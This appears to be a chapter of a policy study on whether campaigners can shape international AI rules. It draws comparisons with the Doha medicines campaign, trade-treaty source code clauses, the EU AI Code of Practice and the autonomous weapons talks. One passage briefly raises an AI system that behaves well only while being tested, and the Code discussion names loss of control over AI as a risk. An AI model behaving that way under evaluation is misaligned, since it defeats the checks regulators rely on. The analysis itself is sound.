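Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, made the general case in his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global* and summarised it in an online debate, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. By great powers he meant the governments that regulate the largest markets, then the United States and the European Union. Effective global rules exist when the great powers agree, he argued, and do not exist when they disagree. Whether they agree depends on what he called adjustment costs, which are the costs to firms and voters at home of changing the existing rules. He tested the theory on four subjects:

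| Subject | What the US and EU wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Running the internet | Both gained from common technical rules at little cost, but privacy and free speech divided governments | Effective technical rules under private management; each government kept its own rules on the rest |
| Financial standards | Both wanted stricter rules after the crises of the 1990s | They set the standards in small clubs, although poorer countries faced high costs |
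| Genetically modified food | They disagreed, and change would have been costly for farmers and biotech firms | Rival standards, with other countries divided between them |
| Patents on medicines | Both opposed a broad health exception | The Doha Declaration, followed by trade deals with stricter patent rules |

Weak states can block a text in an organisation where every member has a say, but strong states can move the issue to another body, a tactic Drezner calls forum-shopping. When the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, looked like an obstacle on internet governance, the United States and the EU set up a separate body, ICANN. Drezner sees the TRIPS-plus agreements as another example of this tactic.

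Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, treats the Doha Declaration as a hard test of his argument because the moral case for medicines was unusually strong and the WTO could enforce its rules. He thinks the United States and the EU, neither of which wanted the declaration, accepted it because, two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they needed a successful trade round and had no other forum that could deliver one. They regained much of what they had conceded once that pressure eased. The United States, for example, put rules stricter than TRIPS into its trade agreements. Most of these agreements came with side letters stating that nothing in them should infringe on the declaration, but the legal scholar Frederick Abbott argued that the letters were worded more restrictively than the declaration. In a reply on Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner added that governments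 were getting better at making gestures towards campaigners and then undercutting them.

Drezner, writing six years after Doha, called the effect of such campaigns "ephemeral", but governments were still issuing compulsory licences more than 20 years after Doha. Sell objects that market size cannot explain why the United States got stronger rules in 1994, because it already had a huge market when it failed to get them in 1979 and 1985.

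His narrower claim, that strong states will move a subject to another forum when the current one becomes inconvenient, has held up better and already applies to AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The countries signed it at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chip supply chains. China was promoting its own AI organisation at the same time. A safety rule that campaigners won at the UN would have to compete with both.

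### Agendas more than solutions

A third reason for scepticism is that campaigners may have less influence once a subject is on the agenda. In *Global public action in health and pharmaceutical policies*, a working paper from the Open University in Britain, Koivusalo and Mackintosh (2009) concluded that campaigners had been effective at setting agendas but had much less influence over solutions. Koivusalo and Mackintosh drew on academic literature, official documents, material from public email lists, and interviews with 15 campaigners and five officials. They also observed some of the negotiations, including those of a WHO working group on innovation and intellectual property.

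They found that the campaign changed aid far more than it changed patent rules. Donors created the Global Fund and Unitaid, which brought medicines to many more people, while the global rules on intellectual property remained much as before. After Doha, negotiators also dropped the Amsterdam statement's proposal to allow exports under TRIPS's clause on limited exceptions and chose instead the system that only Rwanda ever used.

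Koivusalo and Mackintosh trace this partly to how campaigners framed the issue. The groups with the most money and reach, such as MSF and Oxfam, were development organisations, so they talked about access to medicines in poor countries. Rich governments could then treat high drug prices as a problem for aid budgets. Middle-income countries gained little, because they were not poor enough for most of the help but still had to obey the patent rules. In some countries, HIV funding exceeded the rest of the national health budget, which distorted health systems.

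The authors conducted few interviews and do not claim to separate the campaigners' influence precisely from that of governments. Indian activists told them that the issue had worried people in developing countries during the TRIPS negotiations, well before the Northern campaign, which makes it harder to credit the campaign even with setting the agenda. The authors still regard the Doha Declaration's interpretation of TRIPS as a clear gain.

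Governments could respond to AI campaigners in a similar way. If campaigners ask for mandatory limits, governments might instead fund research institutes, training for poorer countries or another summit. These might be useful, and ministers could present them as an answer to public concern, but companies could still train whatever models they liked.

### Why AI may be harder

The companies that matter most are in two rival countries. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If only one country accepted a limit, the other would be free to overtake it. Drezner predicted in *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that campaigners would rarely influence all the great powers at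 once, and that this would become harder as the number of great powers grew. He also pointed out that activists had an easier time in Europe and America than in much of Asia. Protests like those that embarrassed Al Gore in 1999, for example, would be hard to repeat in Beijing.

Within each country, private companies hold much of the power. Chesterman argues that a few firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments can still control these firms if they choose. For example, American limits on chip exports have restricted who can train advanced models. But such controls depend on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models, and the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule.

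Governments also increasingly treat AI as a security matter, which tends to exclude outsiders. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers. The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to the institute that normally sets technical standards. Campaigners cannot easily dispute a test whose method is secret. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that even in forums open to companies and civil society, governments kept control of the agenda, negotiations and implementation.

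Cheap generics in poor countries hurt one industry, in markets that brought it little revenue. But a binding limit on frontier AI would restrain the strongest states in a technology they regard as a source of military and economic power. Chesterman notes that large parts of the economy now depend on AI companies' success. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, he observes, the states most able to use such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

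In Drezner's theory, however, adjustment costs are lowest before firms and voters have invested in the existing arrangements. Campaigners therefore have a reason to seek rules early, before more of the economy depends on unrestricted development.

### What the United States and China say

On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he added, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead, which would cover strict domestic rules as well as international ones. Either version rules out the mandatory testing that 20 countries had called for in September.

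The speech came days after Washington moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

China speaks more favourably of international cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meeting President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. He also called for wider use of AI in industry and freer movement of data across borders. Chinese officials describe their proposed World AI Cooperation Organization mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Supporting this kind of cooperation does not commit China to limits on its own laboratories.

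The US and Chinese governments have reached narrow agreements with each other. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in a television interview in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

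Neither agreement restricts what companies may train or release. Sceptics would expect this pattern, in which two powers privately settle what suits them both and no one else gets a vote. Campaigners had also asked for human control over weapons, but it is hard to tell whether they persuaded the two leaders or asked for something both already wanted.

### The argument from speed

The medicines campaign took 32 months from the first Geneva meeting on compulsory licences, in March 1999, to the Doha Declaration. The waiver on exports took another 21. By the UN panel's estimate, the software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. If that rate held, the growth over any period would be 2 raised to the number of months divided by the doubling time:

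| Period | Months | Growth if size doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Geneva meeting to the Doha Declaration (March 1999 to November 2001) | 32 | 24 times | 256 times |
| First Geneva meeting to the export waiver (March 1999 to August 2003) | 53 | 190 times | 9,700 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention, from opening for signature to one ratification (September 2024 to October 2026) | 25 | 12 times | 76 times |
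| January 2024 to December 2026 | 35 | 32 times | 430 times |

The range is wide, and growth on software tasks may not carry over to other abilities. But even at the slower rate, AI systems would be able to handle tasks 24 times as large by the end of a Doha-length negotiation as at its start. By contrast, the drugs patients needed in 2001 were largely the ones campaigners had asked for in 1999.

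The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and lawmakers had to add rules for generative AI in a hurry before adopting the Act in 2024. Chesterman relates such cases to a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. A technology is easy to control early on, when its harms are uncertain, but hard to control by the time they are clear.

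This argument is strongest against detailed treaties that take years to negotiate and set fixed technical limits. It has less force against a simple duty, such as reporting serious incidents, which need not change with each new model. Governments have also produced texts about AI quickly. The Paris Call came about two months after the September call for mandatory testing, though its language was weaker.

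### Replies to the sceptics

One objection to this view is that great powers opposed the Doha Declaration and still had to accept it. Ann Florini, a global governance scholar who replied to Drezner in the Cato debate, argued that he also missed what companies did afterwards. GlaxoSmithKline gave a South African generics maker the rights to its AIDS medicines. Merck cut its prices so far that Brazil saved millions of dollars compared with making the drugs itself. Competition from generics probably contributed to those decisions, so campaigners cannot claim all the credit. Her point still applies to AI, where public pressure might lead companies to change how they test or release models without a treaty.

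Doha is a weaker guide to what governments will do. In 2001 the United States wanted a trade round that developing countries could block. It is less clear what the United States or China now wants from other countries badly enough to accept a limit on its own AI companies.

Optimists also point to growing public concern about AI. Florini argued that groups inside and outside a country compete to define the state's interest, so campaigners do not face a fixed one. The American position has changed somewhat. Chesterman reports that cybersecurity worries led the Trump administration to set up its voluntary scheme for access to models before release.

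Frightening events do not always change policy, however. Drezner recalled two American food scares after 2000. One began when StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only for animal feed, turned up in human food. The other was a limited outbreak of mad cow disease. Both gave campaigners an opportunity, but public opinion shifted only modestly and the regulation of genetically modified food did not change significantly.

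Fears about security have also led to treaties before, so treating AI as a security matter need not prevent agreement. Chesterman goes further and argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The taboo on chemical weapons grew out of the First World War, and governments agreed the Geneva Protocol against them in 1925, a decade after the first large gas attack, at Ypres. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came faster and without a war, but Chesterman contrasts it with climate change, on which governments have struggled to act despite broad scientific agreement about the problem.

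Sceptics can accept these examples because their claim is about who makes the rules. The United States and China might well agree on limits after a serious accident, but campaigners would not necessarily have any say in them. The two agreements of autumn 2026 give campaigners little reason to expect that they would.

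## Source code clauses and the view that influence comes through technical text

A third view is that outside groups gain more by working on trade clauses, codes of practice and technical standards, because these texts determine what a general promise obliges anyone to do. Sceptics, by contrast, judge campaigners by whether they can get a treaty past the United States and China.

The medicines campaign gives this view some support. Negotiators at Doha argued for months over "shall" and "should", and the compulsory licence, the freedom governments later used most, rests on dry wording about who chooses the grounds for granting one. Technical text also favours people with specialist knowledge, which some small groups have. But companies employ far more specialists, and TRIPS grew out of a draft by about a dozen companies.

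The source code clause is the closest thing to TRIPS in AI. Like TRIPS, it is part of a trade treaty, protects what companies own, and limits what governments can demand from them. Campaigners helped keep one out of a major agreement in 2024.

### What the clause forbids

The best-known source code clause is Article 19.16 of the 2018 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The agreement is known in the US as USMCA, and Global Affairs Canada publishes the text as the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. The article begins, "No Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, a source code". Source code is the instructions that programmers write, and the ban also covers any algorithm expressed in it.

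The ban applies when a government makes disclosure a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. It protects only software owned by a person from another member country. Canada therefore may not require an American company to disclose its code to sell there, but the article does not limit what American regulators can demand from American companies.

A second paragraph makes an exception that lets a regulator or court order a company to hand over code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as there are safeguards against leaks.

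If the exception does not apply, a government can still try to justify a breach. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) explains that trade agreements usually have a security exception and general exceptions for aims such as protecting health. The general exceptions are hard to use because the government has to prove its case. The security exception is less demanding.

Other agreements word the clause differently, and some have none. The table draws on Irion and on *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a brief for British policymakers.

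| Agreement | What it protects | What a government may still require |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact | Mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | Changes to code so that it complies with the law, but not access to it |
| USMCA | All software, and algorithms expressed in its code | Access for regulators and courts in a specific case |
| EU–UK | All software | Access for courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of people online |
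| UK–Ukraine | All software, and algorithms embedded in its code | Access for regulators, courts and approved conformity assessment bodies, which check products against rules |
| RCEP, an Asia-Pacific pact | No clause | No limit from this source |

The exceptions have generally become wider as governments have started to regulate AI, but the older and narrower texts remain in force.

### Inspecting a model before release

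Suppose Canada passed a law banning the sale of any frontier model until a regulator had inspected its code and training pipeline, meaning the software and data used to build it. An American company owns the model, so Article 19.16 applies. The law makes access a condition of sale, which the article forbids for anything that counts as source code. Because the agreement does not define that term, the answer depends on what the regulator wants to see:

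| What the regulator asks for | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Training code, and scripts that filter the data | Yes |
| A training method written into that code | Yes, as an algorithm expressed in source code |
| The model's weights | Unsettled, because they are learned numbers that nobody wrote as instructions |
| Training data | Probably not, though Jones and colleagues warn that a broad reading could include it |
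| Permission to question the model through its interface | Disputed. Irion counts interfaces as source code, but a regulator can send questions through one without reading its code |
| Test results and written safety reports | No |

Canada would need the exception for the first two items. The exception covers an "inspection" or "examination", and it doesn't require that the model has already caused harm or gone on sale. It would very probably apply if the regulator opened a file on one model because early tests had raised a concern.

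The law in the example is harder to defend because it demands code from every developer. Canada could argue that each review is a specific examination of a specific model. The United States could answer that this reading of the exception would leave the rule with no effect. Irion favours the stricter interpretation, under which the exception covers individual cases after the fact and a law requiring checks on all products before sale conflicts with the ban. Jones and colleagues report the same criticism of American agreements. The two opinions are not independent, since Irion helped to write the brief. The earlier paper also had a $5,000 grant managed by Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns against the clause. No trade panel appears to have ruled on this question.

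A second problem is that the exception only covers a company making its code available "to the regulatory body". A regulator with few AI specialists would probably want help from an outside laboratory. The article does not mention such help, though the regulator could perhaps hire the laboratory as a contractor bound to secrecy. But a law that gave academics or consumer groups their own right to see the code would fall outside the exception.

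As a last resort, Canada could invoke the security exception, which lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. That would be easier to justify for a model that can break into power grids than for one that makes biased lending decisions. So the source code clause is probably a smaller obstacle to frontier safety rules than to the discrimination audits that most of its critics had in mind.

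A careful government could also write a law that requires test results, safety reports and supervised use of the model from every developer, and code only when something looks wrong. But without routine review of the training code, it could miss a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Irion gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were programmed to cheat on emissions tests. During the American investigation, academics reviewed the code and identified the section responsible.

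Jones and colleagues report that the EU reduced its ambitions for the AI Act during drafting so that the Act would fit the source code clauses in its trade agreements. This avoided a legal dispute, so counting trade complaints would underestimate the effect of these clauses.

### The case for the clause

Companies wanted the clause because some governments, China's being the usual example, have made foreign firms disclose valuable technology to enter the market. Code given to a ministry may later reach a local competitor. Attackers can also search disclosed code for weaknesses. BSA, a trade association for software companies, wants the United States to keep the USMCA ban on forced disclosure of source code, algorithms and other trade secrets.

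Both concerns apply to frontier AI. A stolen training method could save a rival years of work, and a regulator's copy of the code is one more copy to protect. Safety groups that want companies to guard their models against theft cannot dismiss these concerns.

It is less clear that the clause provides the protection companies want. Jones and colleagues find little evidence that it does, partly because the governments that force disclosure have not signed treaties containing it. Copyright and trade secret law already cover code, and a company can sue under those laws itself, whereas usually only governments can enforce a trade agreement. The industry's best answer is that rules spread from willing countries to unwilling ones. A clause in a WTO agreement could have bound China, which was taking part in the talks but opposed the ban.

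### The campaign and the American withdrawal

The WTO talks on electronic commerce began in December 2017, when 71 members agreed to explore new rules. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the talks, which grew to 91 members. The participants were working on a plurilateral agreement, one among some WTO members rather than all. In 2019 the United States proposed a ban on requiring access to source code, along with rules to let data flow freely across borders.

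Technology companies had helped to shape the American position. *How the Biden Administration Took the Pen Away* (2023), a New York Times column reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes research by Wendy Li, who once worked in the US trade representative's office. Li obtained emails in which American negotiators and lobbyists for Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon exchanged suggested wording for the USMCA's digital chapter. The companies were therefore working on technical text well before their critics.

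In May 2023, 14 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and Public Citizen, wrote to President Biden about the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a separate set of American-led talks. They warned that secrecy for source code and algorithms could block audits for racial bias, according to Center for Digital Democracy's *Groups ask White House to not undermine ability to protect civil rights* (2023). In July Rethink Trade, a programme of an anti-monopoly group, published a report on AI and trade secrecy. In the press release, American Economic Liberties Project's *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden’s Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations* (2023), it accused industry of trying to forbid mandatory government reviews of AI before release.

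In October the United States paused similar proposals in the Indo-Pacific talks. On 25 October it told WTO negotiators that it no longer supported its own proposals on data and source code. According to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, the Americans wanted to "provide enough policy space" for debate at home. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for trade, called the decision a "win for China".

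The campaigners welcomed it, sometimes in exaggerated terms. Pax Christi USA's *Organizational Sign-On Letter Thanking President Biden & USTR Tai* (2024) claimed that the clause would "forbid meaningful government oversight altogether". The USMCA text contradicts this, because it lets a regulator inspect code in a specific case.

On 26 July 2024 the negotiators published a text without a source code clause. *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* (2025), by the Canadian think tank IISD, lists the text's 38 articles, which cover matters such as electronic signatures, spam, data protection and customs duties. IISD says the American withdrawal led to the removal of the provisions on data. Of the 91 participants, 82 endorsed the text. The United States did not, and its ambassador said more work was needed, including on the essential security exception.

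### Who changed the American position

The best evidence that campaigners mattered comes from an opponent, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby that used freedom of information requests to get emails from the trade representative's office. The emails show that on 19 January 2023 Lori Wallach of Rethink Trade sent a memo on digital trade rules to the trade representative, Katherine Tai, and to Tai's chief of staff and a senior adviser, Beth Baltzan. Baltzan had been a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, another group that opposed the old rules. Nine months later Tai dropped proposals of the kind the memo criticised.

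The Chamber concludes that these groups drove the decision, but it had reason to make a policy it disliked look like the work of a few insiders. The emails show that campaigners had early access to senior officials and gave them detailed arguments, but they don't establish what Tai would have done without the memo. Baltzan may not have needed persuading.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of large technology companies, may also have influenced Tai's decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that her office seemed to know about the discussions by the end of August 2023. After the announcement, her staff and Tai's worked together on media coverage and on a letter defending the decision. In November the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) published a letter in which she and other members of Congress thanked Biden and Tai for suspending parts of the Indo-Pacific text. Most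 of this evidence concerns how the two offices defended the decision rather than how Tai reached it, though Warren's known support would have made the decision politically easier.

Tai's office explained the decision at the time by saying that regulators and Congress needed room to act (Lawder, 2023, *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*). In December Tai added that developments in AI had been a "wake-up call", according to *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, a critical account by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found emails between Tai's office and the two federal antitrust agencies. The Chamber says the emails confirm that the agencies influenced the Indo-Pacific proposals, but the government withheld about 40% of the 112 pages and heavily redacted the rest.

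These explanations are compatible. Most likely, campaigners supplied the analysis to officials who already distrusted large technology companies, and the prospect of AI regulation gave those officials a public reason to act. Because the decision depended on who held office, it could last only as long as they did. In October 2025, Public Citizen (2025) asked the Trump administration to rework the USMCA's digital provisions, including Article 19.16, in the agreement's scheduled review. A year later nothing had changed, according to the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals.

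The WTO clause might have failed even if the United States, its strongest supporter, had not withdrawn. When Irion wrote in 2022, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine also supported the clause, but China and some developing countries opposed it.

### Civil society on both sides

In February 2024 the ACLU (2024) published a letter to Tai and two cabinet secretaries criticising the withdrawal. Its seven organisational signatories included the Center for Democracy & Technology, Freedom House, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favours the technology industry. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology had also signed the May 2023 letter warning against secrecy for algorithms.

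Four weeks before the ACLU's letter, dozens of consumer and digital rights groups had welcomed the withdrawal in a statement, ARTICLE 19's *Consumer & Digital Rights Groups Call On Governments* (2024). They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now, Privacy International and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. They said the proposed clause would make it hard to require audits of AI systems before launch, and would stop academics and consumer groups from investigating suspected bias. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German branch of the movement behind Wikipedia, also signed, so the Wikimedia movement had members on both sides.

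The split was mainly about data. The groups behind the February letter feared that governments would force companies to store data locally and then use it against dissidents. They mentioned Rwanda, where the authorities have used private messages to prosecute critics. The other side feared that unrestricted data flows would weaken privacy law. Both concerns are about human rights, but they lead to opposite trade rules.

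The two sides were much closer on source code. The ACLU's February letter supported protection against forced disclosure but called for enough openness to guard against discrimination, and argued that carefully written exceptions could achieve both. The January groups called a source code rule unnecessary and premature. An official who wanted to keep the ban could still cite the ACLU letter as proof that civil liberties groups disagreed with the campaign.

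### The clause comes back

Removing a source code clause from one text does not keep it out of others. The USMCA, the CPTPP and the US–Japan digital agreement still contained such clauses, and campaigners had not won any text that a government could cite in its defence, as health ministries could cite the Doha Declaration. The United States then started asking for source code commitments again in bilateral deals.

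In October 2025 Malaysia signed a reciprocal trade agreement with the United States, which had threatened it with higher tariffs. Malaysia promised not to make American firms hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business there. It also agreed to consult the United States before entering any digital trade agreement that would endanger essential American interests. Indonesia signed a reciprocal agreement with the United States in February 2026.

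The TRIPS-plus deals that followed Doha had the same pattern. The countries concerned matter for regional rules because Malaysia and Indonesia belong to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. ASEAN ministers announced in October 2025 that they had largely finished negotiating the group's own digital economy agreement. A member that must consult Washington, or has already promised to protect American source code, has less freedom to support a different approach in the region.

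Some gains have lasted longer. New Zealand stopped negotiating source code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms. Jones and colleagues described this as current policy in 2024. The next minister may find it harder to set aside a domestic tribunal's finding than a negotiating position.

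The WTO text has survived too, but its legal status is uncertain. Adding it to the WTO's treaties requires consensus, and seven members, including India, South Africa and Brazil, objected in February 2025. At the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members decided to go ahead under interim arrangements, according to the WTO's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). The United States stayed out, according to Kanth's *MC14* (2026). Two days after the announcement, a WTO-wide ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions expired for the first time since 1998, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). This gave the 66 another reason to want their own agreement.

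By July there were 67 participants, and members were still disputing whether they could use the WTO's staff and Director-General to run the agreement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) quotes the American position that it is "not a WTO agreement". Switzerland opened a public consultation on the agreement from 14 October until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, in *WTO*). If the agreement takes effect, its members will have shared digital trade rules that do not restrict access to source code.

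### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gave outsiders a chance to write rules for frontier models directly. The AI Act requires makers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets out how. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must still comply and show it some other way. Like the Doha Declaration, the Code guides the reading of a binding text without replacing it.

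The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which started in autumn 2024. More than 1,000 people and organisations contributed, including AI developers, smaller firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin nonprofit. People from the AI safety movement therefore helped write the text, which is a much stronger position than handing a memo to a negotiator.

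After three public drafts, the final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the few companies with the largest models, contains much of what safety groups wanted:

| Subject | What the chapter requires | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Companies must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI | Discrimination is not one of the four |
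| Outside testing | Independent evaluators must test the model as well as the company's own staff | A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches and finds no qualified evaluator |
| Reports | The AI Office receives a safety framework and a report on each model | The public may get only a summary, and only where this helps to manage the risks |
| Serious incidents | Companies must report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The first report can be incomplete |

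Including loss of control is the clearest gain for safety groups, because officials had often treated it as speculative. It is less certain how much credit the groups deserve. Leading companies had already promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks and set risk thresholds, so parts of the chapter turned existing practice into something a regulator could check. The duty to use outside evaluators went further than those promises.

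Rights groups did worse than safety groups. Early drafts required every company to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider, while the safety groups' main concerns stayed on the compulsory list. Both took part in the same process, but the safety groups had allies among the drafters and asked for tests that companies were already running. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, complained that developers had separate workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less access.

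Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it found the safety rules less burdensome than those on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, as companies are free to do.

Companies can rely on the Code only until the EU has a formal standard on the same subject. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, write such standards through technical committees, and Jones and colleagues expect AI regulation to depend heavily on them and on their international counterparts, ISO and IEC. Consumer organisations and trade unions can join the European committees and comment on drafts, but the national standards bodies do the voting. The work is unpaid and takes years, which favours companies that can assign staff to it. Groups that want to keep what they won in the Code would have to win it again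 in these committees, with fewer allies among the drafters.

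## Forums and decision rules, tested on the autonomous weapons talks

The three views first disagree about where governments make a rule and how they adopt it. Optimists point to Doha, where the WTO's consensus rule let developing countries hold up a trade round that rich states wanted. Sceptics answer that strong states will leave any forum that obstructs them. People who work on technical text care more about who sees the drafts.

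Under consensus, a text passes only if every state present prefers it to no text, so the state least concerned about failure limits how far the deal can go. In 2001 the United States and the EU strongly wanted to avoid failure. But a powerful state that is content with the status quo loses nothing by objecting, and the others have to make concessions to win its agreement. Campaigners have faced this problem for more than a decade in the talks on autonomous weapons, their longest effort to get a treaty on a use of AI.

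### From a campaign to an agreed text

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a report asking governments to ban fully autonomous weapons in advance. In April 2013 a coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Seven months later the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers.

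That was faster than the medicines campaign, which needed 27 months to get from its first Geneva meeting to a special session of the TRIPS Council. But the autonomous weapons talks did not produce binding rules. Governments met informally from 2014 and in a formal expert group from 2017, and in 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. A review conference in 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate, because Russia, the United States, India and others would not accept one. The convention's routine business also suffered. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, reported that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

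In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days in all and worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. It adopted the result by consensus in early September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial machine transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, has his account of what the text covers:

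- a description of the weapons in question
- a statement that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to them
- a requirement of human control and judgement, with some detail on how people should exercise it
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, including a requirement that users can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

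The third element shows how much campaigners influenced the wording. Article 36, a British group in the campaign, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The Pentagon's 2012 directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The agreed text includes both "control" and "judgment".

Governments that wanted a treaty were less pleased with the text than in den Bosch, who called it "monumental". Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations, because a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, identifies them as the United States and Russia. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but Austria's statement fits his account.

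### Who wanted a treaty and who did not

Counts of supporters range from seven to 163, depending on what a government had to do to be counted. The 163 are states that voted for a UN General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the seven are states that formally proposed a negotiating mandate. The counts in between come from the campaign's own monitoring project, joint statements described in Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026), a Reuters report carried as The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, and a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

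| What the states did | Number | Named in |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the General Assembly's 2026 resolution | 163 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Signalled support for a treaty at some point | 130 | Løvold |
| Backed binding rules on a short timetable in November 2026 | About 100 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Declared in September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate | More than 70 | Future of Life Institute |
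| Called in October for a strict negotiating mandate | 50 | Bot Mutiny |
| Formally proposed the mandate | 7 | Løvold |

Support for negotiating had grown. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). If the 100 or so supporters in November were all parties to the CCW, they would have exceeded the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority of its 128 parties, but the CCW does not make decisions by vote.

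Their main reason was legal certainty. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, which could weaken it for everyone, and that one more round of discussion would settle nothing. In its working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the agreed elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. Nigeria's defence minister said at a forum in New York that effective rules must also assure states that restraint will not harm their security.

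Russia opposed new rules outright. At the September meeting it said that existing humanitarian law fully covered these weapons, that nobody had made a convincing case for further limits, and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what that meant. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States also preferred to leave controls to individual states. Israel sided with them. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

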